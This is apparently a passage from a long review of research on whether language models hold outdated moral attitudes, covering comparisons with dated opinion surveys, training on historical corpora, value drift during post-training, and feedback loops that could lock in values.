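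The inductive argument has a different weakness. Its count of past errors relies on today's values, but its conclusion is that those values are probably unreliable in some respect. The two are consistent, since we can be surer that slavery was wrong than that we have made no mistakes ourselves. But relying on today's values makes the count less certain than it looks, and relativists would reject the count altogether.

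Even if Williams is right, his argument doesn't identify the mistake. It gives a reason to doubt the current majority view, but not to prefer an older view or the latest proposal for reform. He recommends doing more research and writing laws that later generations can easily change. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject.

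### What a survey can show

A survey can show that a model's attitudes lag behind a population's. If 60% of a country approved of something in 2015 and 72% approve in 2025, a model whose answers match the 2015 figure is ten years behind on that question. Calling the lag a moral error requires a separate argument that the newer attitude is better. In 1820, a model that matched public opinion would have shown no lag even though it accepted slavery, and a model that agreed with the abolitionist John Woolman would have looked badly wrong.

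Reversals in public opinion make even a model's lag hard to measure. In the example of immigrants as neighbours, a model that gives the welcoming answer about 42% of the time could reflect opinion from around 1995 or be nearly up to date. A model that gives it 65% of the time is behind the population in 2025, even though its answers are more liberal. The measured lag also depends on which population is used, because a model that matches current opinion in one country may match opinion from twenty years ago in another. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using many questions with different histories and naming the population and year for each comparison.

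Questions about laws are easier to assess. The answer to "Is assisted dying legal in this country?" depends on the date, and researchers can test models on it as they would on questions about who holds an office. They can also test factual claims behind a norm, such as the claim that women are unfit for politics. An outdated answer about a law or a factual claim is an error whatever one thinks about moral progress.

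### Reporting the disagreement

One response to these difficulties is for an assistant to report a moral disagreement and its history instead of adopting the latest majority view. If asked whether assisted dying is wrong, it would state the law in the user's country, describe how opinion has changed there and elsewhere, set out the main arguments on each side, and point out which factual claims have turned out to be false. Buchanan and Powell's conditions for reliable judgement, though not written about AI, support this approach because users would learn about alternatives and past revisions they might not otherwise hear of. The approach also works better when opinion reverses or differs between countries.

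In 1820, an assistant that gave balanced accounts of moral questions would have presented slavery as a question on which respectable people differed. If it had also described each side in proportion to its share of the text, it would have given slavery's defenders nine times as much space as its opponents. It would have done better to give the reasons on each side and say who was missing from the debate. But few people today would want a balanced account of whether slavery is wrong, so someone still has to decide which questions are open, and that decision is itself a moral judgement.

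Many norms also affect an assistant's work when nobody has asked a moral question. An assistant drafting a job reference has to decide whether to mention that the applicant has young children, and a history of attitudes to working mothers wouldn't settle that decision. The assistant has to follow some norm, which will come from its training unless the user or developer has specified one.

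## Whether models hold the moral attitudes of earlier years

A model can inherit an outdated norm from its corpus only if training on texts from different periods gives models different attitudes. Small experiments suggest that it does, though the measurements are crude.

An early method used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used separate embeddings made from American texts of each decade and measured how strongly the embeddings linked adjectives with women or with men. The results for the 1970s and 1990s correlated with the ratings people gave the same adjectives in surveys in 1977 and 1990.

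### Moral scores from old books and news

*The Moral Choice Machine*, published in 2020, extended this approach from stereotypes to judgements of right and wrong. It used an encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The researchers compared a question q, such as "Should I kill people?", with the answers "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not":

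$$\text{score} = \cos(\text{yes}, q) - \cos(\text{no}, q)$$

The cosine measures how similar two lists of numbers are, and is 1 when they point in the same direction. A positive score means the question is closer to "yes" than to "no". The researchers averaged the scores over ten wordings, such as "Is it okay to…" and "Is it good behavior to…".

They then trained the encoder further on texts from different periods and ranked more than 120 actions from most to least approved:

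| Action | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 | News 1987 | News 2008–09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Become a good parent | 26 | 75 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Go to church | 110 | 73 | 57 | 94 | 27 |
| Divorce my wife | 47 | 28 | 123 | 123 | 125 |
| Kill people | 75 | 98 | 122 | 107 | 84 |

The rankings clearly depend on the texts, but they are a poor record of past moral attitudes. For books from 1510 to 1699, when religion dominated public life, going to church ranked near the bottom and torturing a friend ranked third from the top. The word "divorce" does not occur in the 1987 news, so its low rank there can't reflect how the word was used there. The encoder had already been trained on modern websites, news and Wikipedia, which probably still influenced the scores.

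Pleasant words also affect the scores. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored +0.019. The experiment shows that old text can change a network's moral associations, but it can't show that the network has acquired the period's morals.

### Training on one decade at a time

Gender stereotypes are easier to check because researchers have survey ratings from the past. In *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of four early language models, each on 30 million words of American text from the 1990s. The models had no post-training and included GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. The researchers then compared the models' associations between adjectives and gender with survey ratings from 1990.

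Before the extra training, all four models matched the ratings less well than simple word embeddings made from the 1990s text alone, which themselves explained only about 10% of the variation. The extra training generally improved the match, most for BERT. This may be because the models' original corpora mixed several periods, or because the extra training improved how the models represented single words, whatever the decade. A comparison with models trained on text from another decade would help to separate these explanations.

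*When More Data Is Not Enough* compared surveys with versions of BERT, each further pretrained on text from one decade between the 1910s and the 2010s. The model that best matched a survey was not always the one trained on text from the survey's decade. The researchers also trained models on corpora that started with the 1950s and added one decade at a time. These models behaved much like the single-decade models, but their changes came later relative to major historical events.

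We would expect this delay if text from older decades still influenced the model, but the study did not test this by varying the proportions of old and new text. Published writing may also express a change in attitudes years before or after people report it to pollsters, so a model could match the frequencies in its corpus exactly and still differ from the population in its attitudes.

### Measuring the distance from a dated survey

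The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has collected answers in more than 120 countries and regions, usually from at least 1,000 people in each. It repeats many questions in successive waves, and the last three ran from 2005 to 2009, 2010 to 2014 and 2017 to about 2022. Some questions are about moral issues such as abortion, and others are about trust, religion, work or the environment.

Three recent studies compare models' answers with these waves. All three ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option, because earlier research found this more accurate than repeatedly sampling single answers. Two of them then use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move people along the answer scale to turn one set of responses into the other. For K equally spaced options, it is

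$$W(p, q) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} \left| F_p(j) - F_q(j) \right|$$

where $F_p(j)$ is the share of people in p who chose option j or any option before it. The distance is 0 when the two sets of responses are identical, and 1 when everyone is at opposite ends of the scale.

For example, the survey asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule was a good way to govern:

| Year | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad |
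| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 23.1% | 70.1% |
| 2018 | 13.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |

Adding up the shares from the left gives 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9% in 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2% in 2018. The two sets differ by about 25 percentage points on average, so the distance is 0.25. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that compared only the most common answers would have missed a large change.

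### Three studies with different results

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 75 questions that appeared in all of the last three survey waves. The prompt asked how humans might respond, without naming a country or year. They compared each model's answers with human responses from a few countries. The models' answers were closest to the responses from the latest wave.

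The choice of countries favoured this result. For each model, Liu and colleagues kept only the five to eight countries whose responses in the latest wave it matched about as well as the worldwide average response did. This usually excluded a country if the model matched its opinions from 2006 but not its recent ones. Most of the remaining countries were rich, such as Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

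In a much broader study, *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) combined the World Values Survey with the similar International Social Survey Programme to get 408 questions from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, and this time the prompts named the country. For each model, they excluded the quarter of cases in which its undated answer was furthest from every available survey. The undated answer was closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48% of the remaining cases.

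*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) used only ten indicators, but combined them to place each country on a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with physical and economic security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and gender equality. The study tested four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) on 40 countries, each with three or four survey waves since about 1999.

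When a prompt named a country but no year, the models placed the country an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map. But the newest survey wave was the closest match for only 36% of countries with Claude, 42% with GPT, and about 57% with Gemini and Qwen, excluding four countries whose values had hardly changed. The closest wave was on average 7.0 years older than the newest for Claude, 6.0 for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini.

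### How far the results really conflict

The score expected by chance depends on how many surveys a question has, so a score of 46% is not enough to show that models usually hold old attitudes. A random choice picks the newest survey half the time when there are two dates and a quarter of the time when there are four. Saha and colleagues report that Llama 3.3's answer was closest to the newest survey 55% of the time on questions with two dates, against 50% by chance, and 36% of the time on questions with three or more, against 31% by chance. Over all the questions, chance is about 41%.

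The same calculation for the 40 countries on the map gives about 30%:

| | Liu and colleagues | Saha and colleagues | Daryani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions or indicators | 75 | 408 | 10 |
| Countries | 5 to 8 per model | 72 | 40 |
| Survey dates to choose from | 3 | 2 to 5 | 3 or 4 |
| Prompt named the country | No | Yes | Yes |
| Match with the newest survey | Best on average | Closest in 46–48% of cases | Closest for 36–57% of countries |
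| Expected by chance | Not comparable | About 41% | About 30% |

The three studies therefore agree more closely than their headline claims suggest. In all three, the newest survey is the best match, but only by a small margin in individual cases. When Daryani and colleagues averaged the distances over countries, as Liu and colleagues did, they also found that every model was closest to the newest wave and further from each older one.

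The lag of 4.5 to 7.0 years needs similar caution. There is no wave after the newest survey, so any error that moves a model's answer closer to another wave counts as a lag. Choosing waves at random would give an average lag of roughly 1.2 waves. Claude's was 0.97 waves, with a margin of error from 0.69 to 1.25, so it isn't clearly different from chance. Gemini's was 0.67 (0.39 to 0.94), which is below chance, but random error could still explain it. The model's typical error in placing a country may also be larger than the change in that country's values between waves.

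A model can also look current for reasons unrelated to time. Nearly all of the 40 countries moved towards secular values and self-expression during the period, so a model with a general liberal leaning would tend to match their later surveys even if it had learned nothing about when opinion changed. Three of the four models did place countries too far towards self-expression, although three also placed them slightly too far towards tradition.

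These surveys also cannot show whether a model is up to date now. None of the responses are from after 2023, and many are from 2017 or 2018, so a model that matched them perfectly could still be years behind opinion in 2026.

### When attitudes change

Asking about two different years gives better evidence of a time problem. Saha and colleagues built 10,360 pairs of questions that differed only in the year, such as "In France in 2010" and "In France in 2020". Where opinion had changed noticeably, a model that reflected the change should give an estimate for each year that is closer to that year's survey than to the other year's. This happened in only 9 to 15% of cases. In 80 to 87%, both estimates were closer to the same survey, slightly more often the newer one.

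For pairs in which opinion had changed noticeably, DeepSeek-V3 often gave exactly the same percentages for both years, while GPT-5.4 seldom did. When opinion had changed a great deal and a model's two estimates differed, the model usually got the direction right but typically captured only 26 to 40% of the change. The models also predicted noticeable changes in about a third of the cases where opinion had stayed the same.

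The models' accuracy on large changes in opinion varied by topic and region. In the questions from the International Social Survey Programme, both estimates were reasonably accurate for 40% of large changes on family matters, but for only 20% on social inequality. In the World Values Survey, the figure was 35% for Western countries and 16% for the Middle East and North Africa. Where opinion was stable, the models were about equally accurate in both regions, so they have more trouble with how opinion in the Middle East and North Africa has changed than with the region's views in general.

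Naming a year did little for accuracy overall. It improved the estimate in 20 to 44% of cases and worsened it in a similar share. Naming the older year did help in cases where opinion had changed most, reducing the distance by 0.03 to 0.05. Naming the newer year made almost no difference. Daryani and colleagues found the same on their map, where adding the year of the latest survey changed the average error by less than 0.01 units.

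Under the frequency hypothesis, if a model has learned both older and newer answers but the older text outweighs the newer, naming a recent year should bring out the newer answer, as it did for some of Llama 2's answers about office-holders. Naming a recent year did not bring out newer attitudes. The models may already treat an undated question as being about the present, or they may not have learned the newer attitudes separately from the older ones. A year may also be a weak cue for attitudes, because people arguing about abortion online rarely mention the year, whereas a list of ministers gives their dates.

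Reversals are a harder test, because a model can't get them right by predicting that every country becomes more liberal. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries whose values had clearly turned back: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Testing four models on each country gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. They counted a success if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn.

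The models succeeded in four cases: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. Claude also turned sharply at the right wave for Zimbabwe, but covered only 19% of the distance. In most of the other cases, the models did not turn sharply at the right wave. A user who asks about one of these countries may therefore get a picture of steady modernization that the surveys contradict.

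The same study tested whether the models' predictions matched the timing of each country's changes, by shuffling the predicted changes between periods. Qwen's predictions captured more of the total change than any other model's, but they fitted the surveys just as well when shuffled. Only Gemini's predictions fitted better in their original order in every version of the test. Much of the models' apparent knowledge of cultural change could therefore come from a general assumption about the direction in which societies move.

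### Estimating an opinion and holding one

All three studies asked models to estimate what people would say, which is a factual question with a measurable answer. None asked a model what it thought was right. A model could correctly estimate that 60% of a country's people reject divorce and still advise a user from that country that divorce is acceptable. It could also give the same advice while underestimating support for divorce there.

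The prompt used by Liu and colleagues comes closest to eliciting a default answer because it gives no country or year, but it still asks about "how humans may respond". In an earlier comparison of models with US opinion polls, Santurkar and colleagues instead measured the probabilities that models gave to their own multiple-choice answers. They did not compare those answers with polls from earlier years.

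An error in estimating opinion can have moral consequences. If an assistant helping to write a school policy wrongly estimates that most parents oppose sex education, it may suggest a more cautious policy than they want. This is a mistake about parents' views, which more accurate polling data would correct. Comparing the assistant's answers with a survey shows only how well they match public opinion. Whether its own advice is out of date depends on what "out of date" means.

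To measure a model's own attitudes, researchers could ask it to judge specific actions without mentioning any population, and record the probability of each judgement. They could also give it practical tasks, such as drafting a job reference, and see which norms it follows. They would then need to compare the results with how people in several different years judged the same things.

### Present-day norms in the past

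Models asked to write about the past tend to express attitudes that are too modern, the opposite of what one might expect if old text had too much influence on them. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. They used a model they had trained to date prose to estimate when each continuation was written.

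The estimated dates for real passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. The researchers' own GPT-1914, a small base model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text whose estimated dates closely matched those of the real passages, though its prose was less coherent than GPT-4o's.

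A second experiment tested content as well as style. The researchers chose 250 passages on topics that people understood differently in 1914. For example, writers then often thought that the disease beri-beri came from a fungus, and many described non-European places in racial generalizations. The researchers wrote questions that these passages could answer and gave the questions to the models. Experts judged 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for 1914, and 48% of those from the smaller GPT-4o mini. After fine-tuning on about 200 of the passages, GPT-4o mini reached 80%.

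The experts found this hard to judge. In the paper's words, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" So the researchers ran a clearer test, in which other experts saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o mini's 4%.

These results don't refute frequency matching in general. Underwood and colleagues note that most of GPT-4o's training text came from the twenty-first century, so writing from 1914 is a small minority in its corpus. Modern attitudes would therefore outweigh older ones. But a model that matched frequencies within each context should have continued a 1913 passage in the manner of 1913. GPT-4o did not, perhaps because the cue was too weak or because post-training had given it a fixed modern style.

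The results are evidence against the idea that models have absorbed the morals of all past text equally. They give little support to the worry that an assistant will defend the racial views of 1914 by default. A similar worry about attitudes from 2005 is more plausible, because the web already contained a great deal of text by then, and much of it may still be in the corpus.

### What base models could add

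All the models in the three survey studies, as well as GPT-4o, had been through post-training, so their answers reflect both pretraining and later choices by their developers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models match recent opinion both because the people who rated answers during post-training held recent views and because social media has made recent text more plentiful. Their experiment can't show whether post-training covered up older attitudes, as the first explanation implies, or pretraining never favoured them, as the second implies.

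The experiments with BERT and GPT-2 did examine models without post-training, but they measured associations between words. Another study of such a model examined morality itself. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues looked for a direction in BERT's internal numbers that separates approved actions from disapproved ones. They gave each action a moral score based on its position along this direction. The scores correlated strongly with the judgements of 29 students and of a larger group recruited online.

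BERT was trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia, and Schramowski and colleagues suggest that it may mirror English-speaking cultures of the twenty-first century. But they compared it only with people living today. People a hundred years ago would probably have judged many of the actions, such as killing, stealing and helping, in similar ways, so a match on these is weak evidence of which period's morals the model has learned.

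A fairer test would ask a base model and an assistant built from it questions on which opinion has changed by a known amount. If the base model's answers matched surveys from 2005 and the assistant's matched surveys from 2022, pretraining would have produced an older attitude that post-training changed. If both models' answers matched the 2005 surveys, post-training would not have changed that attitude.

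The comparison would need the probabilities that models assign to answers as well as the percentages they state, because a base model may not follow an instruction to estimate survey results. It would also need some questions on which opinion had become more conservative, so that a liberal leaning could not be mistaken for up-to-date attitudes.

An older attitude in the base model would not show that frequency was the cause. Showing that would require counting how often texts from different years in the corpus take each side of a moral question. This is possible in principle with a fully published corpus, such as that of Olmo 3. But it is much harder than counting the pages that name a minister, because a text that mentions an old norm may be defending it, mocking it or describing its history.

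## How values shift or become fixed after pretraining

"Value drift" is a change over time in the values of a society, a model or the people who use the model. Any of these changes can open or close a gap between the model's values and present norms.

Suppose half of a country approves of mothers of young children working full-time, and half of a model's answers express approval. If public approval rises to 70% over ten years, the society has drifted, and the unchanged model is 20 points behind. Retraining the model to 70% would close the gap, but retraining it to 95% would put it 25 points above the public. If the developer instead leaves the model alone and its users adopt its outdated view, their approval falls back to 50%. A survey of those users would then show no lag, even though they and the model both differ from the rest of the country.

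### Which stage of post-training changes a model's values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) tracks when values change in four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using many versions of each saved during post-training. Each version answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Training on example answers had a large, early effect. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on the machine-written examples behind the Alpaca assistant raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points and its share of neutral answers by only 1.

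In both cases, the models moved towards the mix of stances in the examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach values. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is so neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, training on those answers passed that tendency on to models built by other companies.

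The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal. That describes their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, better than those on climate change, where supportive answers rose by 20 and 27 points under two of the three training methods. In most of the pairs, both answers took a similar position and differed mainly in tone or length. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite positions, direct preference optimization (DPO) shifted the model's answers considerably, but mostly towards positions it already favoured. Another method, PPO, barely moved them because it penalizes departures from the starting model.

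Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides similar evidence from a commercial model. It attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to the combination of pretraining and training on example answers, not to later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't extend this finding to other companies' models, and safety behaviour is only loosely related to moral attitudes.

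Comparisons between released models show differences in values but not their causes, because the models differ in corpus and post-training as well as in size or date. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values models express became more concentrated over successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models judged 116 short moral scenarios. Most favored care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more strongly than a US sample did, and each company's larger models were further from the public than its smaller ones.

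A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### How raters and written principles can override the corpus

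Suppose 80% of the relevant training text supports an old norm and 20% a newer one, and the base model matches these frequencies. Raters then compare pairs of answers and prefer the newer norm 90% of the time. In a common form of post-training, the developer uses these ratings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, here log 9. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model. The best trade-off between the two is

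$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{old})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{old})} \times e^{(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})/\beta}$$

With β = 1, the odds of the newer norm rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. With β = 0.5, they rise to 0.25 × 81 = 20.25, a probability of 95%. With β = 0.1, the probability of the old norm falls to almost zero, even though one rater in ten preferred it. Real training can stop well short of this optimum, as the small shifts under PPO show.

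The formula works the same way whether or not the raters' view is newer or better than the corpus majority's, so raters who preferred the old norm would entrench it. The result depends on which raters the developer hired and what they thought at the time.

Written principles can concentrate this influence further. If a developer has another model grade answers against a list of principles, the people who wrote the list replace the raters. One line about treating married and unmarried parents alike could then outweigh thousands of older documents. It would also still apply after public opinion changed, until someone rewrote it.

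The corpus still has some influence at this stage, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favoured different values, and traced this to the base models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data.

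### How lasting the changes are

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance of opinion in post-training data. They chose US survey questions that most people in one group, such as Democrats, answered differently from most people in another, such as Republicans. They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on reworded questions, with one group's answers making up from 0 to 100% of the examples.

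The models exaggerated the majority. On questions the examples had covered, they sided with the larger group at a rate typically 11 to 14 percentage points above that group's share of the examples. This is consistent with frequency matching, because the measure counts only each model's most likely answer, which exaggerates majorities as greedy decoding does. Liu and colleagues found a smaller exaggeration using the full probabilities, but that measure compares the model with each group's actual spread of answers, not with the training mixture.

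They then tried to remove the preferences, using versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of training on example answers could bring every version to an even balance when 40 to 60% of the examples were Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach an even balance. For some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture produced an even balance. How long a value lasts therefore depends heavily on the kind of training that follows.

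Further training can also undo post-training by accident. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) found that when researchers fine-tuned post-trained models in the opposite direction, for example on unsafe answers after safe ones, the models quickly returned towards their pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the proposed reason, that the pretraining corpus is far larger than the post-training data. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), models returned rapidly to their baseline however long the first fine-tuning had lasted. None of these experiments tested outdated norms, but if post-training has covered up an older attitude, a company that later adapts the assistant for its own product might bring that attitude back.

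### A loop between a model and its users

The 2021 warning about value-lock concerned a model with a fixed corpus. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how values could become fixed even if developers keep updating their models. A model learns from people and repeats what it has learned to its users, and the next model learns from those users. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as some beliefs or values becoming dominant and persistent while alternatives dwindle or vanish. They argue that it requires a feedback loop and too much trust.

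Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Users keep making their own imperfect measurements. Each belief consists of an estimate and a weight that represents how precise it is, and combining beliefs means taking a weighted average. The AI multiplies the weight of each user's belief by λ₁, and each user multiplies the weight of the AI's belief by λ₂. A value of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group never settles on the right answer if

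$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2 > 1$$

and eventually reaches it otherwise.

For example, suppose that in a simplified round, ten users want to know how long to boil the toxic bean, and the right answer is 30 minutes. A single test has a weight of 1, and both trust factors are 0.5. By bad luck, the users' first tests average 26 minutes.

1. The AI combines the ten beliefs at half weight. Its answer is 26, with a weight of 10 × 0.5 = 5.
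2. Each user halves the weight of that answer, to 2.5.
3. Each user also runs a second test. These average 30, so a typical user's own two tests average 28, with a weight of 2.
4. The user combines the two:

$$\frac{2 \times 28 + 2.5 \times 26}{2 + 2.5} \approx 26.9$$

All twenty tests average 28, but the users now believe 26.9 because the first ten tests have counted twice, once directly and once through the AI. In the next round, the AI reads the new beliefs and the first tests count again. Even if every later test averages exactly 30, the estimate rises only to 27.6 and stays there, while the users keep growing more confident. With trust factors of 0.3, the product is 0.9, and the users eventually reach 30.

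The mistake is to treat the AI as an independent source, much as someone might count copies of one cookbook as separate opinions. Whether this is likely to cause lock-in depends on how trust changes with the number of users. With 100 users, it is enough for the AI's trust in users (λ₁) and users' trust in the AI (λ₂) to both be just above 0.1. With 100 million, the product λ₁λ₂ need only exceed one in 100 million, which would make lock-in look almost inevitable. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The theorem doesn't show whether developers use data from users in a way that is closer to fixed trust or to trust that falls as the group grows. It also assumes that there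 is a right answer, which people dispute for moral questions, and that users keep testing for it.

### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum, and an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people then revised their views based on how much they were prompted to trust the authority. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

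That is weak evidence about people, because every participant was the same model, the prompt set their trust, and no new evidence arrived. Other set-ups give different results. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), simulated people whose values came from the World Values Survey mostly kept them through repeated conversations. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which groups of only AI models lost diversity, while groups that included people kept a better balance.

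Qiu and colleagues analyzed real users' conversations in WildChat, which covers about 167,000 users over a year. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The stronger result concerns new versions. If models trained on recent users' messages narrow what later users say, the trend should turn downwards when a new version arrives. It did so after all three updates, although one of these results depended on the measure of diversity. In within-person comparisons of the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures,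 but only two of those results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why diversity dropped. Other changes at about the same time could have affected it, and the researchers recommend randomized experiments. The diversity of messages is also only an indirect measure of values. If people began using a new version mainly for homework on one assigned book, their messages would become less diverse without anyone changing their mind. A drop in diversity would count as lock-in only if the lost views did not return.

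### When models learn from other models

A loop can also run from one model to the next, because people publish text that models wrote and developers deliberately train on it. Rare views are the easiest to lose this way. Suppose 1% of the text on a question takes a minority view, and a model that matches this frequency writes 200 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them takes that view is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model can learn the view from that text. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 cuts the view's share from 1% to about 0.01% and raises the chance of losing it in one generation to 98%.

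Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured this kind of loss with rare words. A simple model trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* wrote the training text for its successor, and so on for twelve generations. With no new human text, 20% of the rare words survived, compared with 49% when a tenth of each corpus was human text and 86% when half was. Keeping all the earlier text preserved every rare word. Selecting typical-looking text made the loss much worse. With a larger model, keeping the half of its output to which it assigned the highest probability left 5% of the rare words after ten generations, compared with 57% for a random half. Rare words are only a stand-in for rare views, but sampling can remove either.

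A chain of models can also pass on facts that have stopped being true. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and moved a set share of them to new cities between generations. In one design, every generation restarted from the same pretrained model, the 125-million-parameter OPT. In the other, each generation inherited its predecessor's parameters and trained further. With 30% of each corpus describing the current world and the rest written by the previous model, the later generations performed as follows:

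| People who moved, per generation | Restart: right | Restart: outdated | Inherit: right | Inherit: outdated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on current text answered correctly 52 to 55% of the time and gave outdated answers at most 3% of the time. The old cities therefore came mostly from text written by earlier models or from inherited parameters.

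The models that inherited parameters gave two to three times as many outdated answers as those that restarted, but they were also right more often. Among answers that were or had once been right, the outdated share was almost the same in both designs, at about 25% when a fifth of the people moved and about 40% when two-fifths did. The models that inherited parameters gave more outdated answers largely because they retained more information overall. Restarting reduces outdated answers but also loses a lot of knowledge, at least in a model this small and with facts this simple.

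Values can pass from one model to another even through text that expresses no opinion. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite preferences answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination the researchers tried. A developer could therefore pass on an earlier model's values even after removing all opinionated text from a training set.

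### Who supplies new text

New human text slows all these losses, but people may write less of it if they can ask a model instead. Le supposes that a right answer is worth 1, that finding it out for oneself reduces that value by 0.3, and that asking a model doesn't reduce it. People will then prefer to ask as long as the model is right more than 70% of the time. But people who only ask add nothing new to the next corpus, so the model's accuracy falls as the world changes, until it reaches 70%. At that point asking is no better than finding out, and people are on average no better off than they were without the model.

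How a model selects its answers affects how much of its corpus must come from people who found things out for themselves. If 5% of facts change per generation, that share is 12% when the model gives each answer in proportion to its frequency in the corpus. It rises to 32% when the model always gives the majority answer, because a new fact has no effect until it appears more often than the old one.

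Le's calculation assumes that finding out the answer takes everyone the same effort. If the effort varies, people who find it especially hard do gain from the model. Checking also raises the average benefit, from 0.70 to 0.93, if it takes 0.05 in effort and users look further when an answer is wrong. Le did not test any of this with real users, and checking is harder for moral claims, which users can't look up as they would an address.

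### Why lock-in may not happen

In practice, developers replace their models every few months, and each new corpus includes recent human writing about court rulings, elections and changed attitudes. In Le's experiments, even a modest share of new text stopped the decline in rare words. Qiu and colleagues also mention that fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without imitating people can counter lock-in. They suggest that diversity among GPT-3.5 users may have risen because people found more uses for the model.

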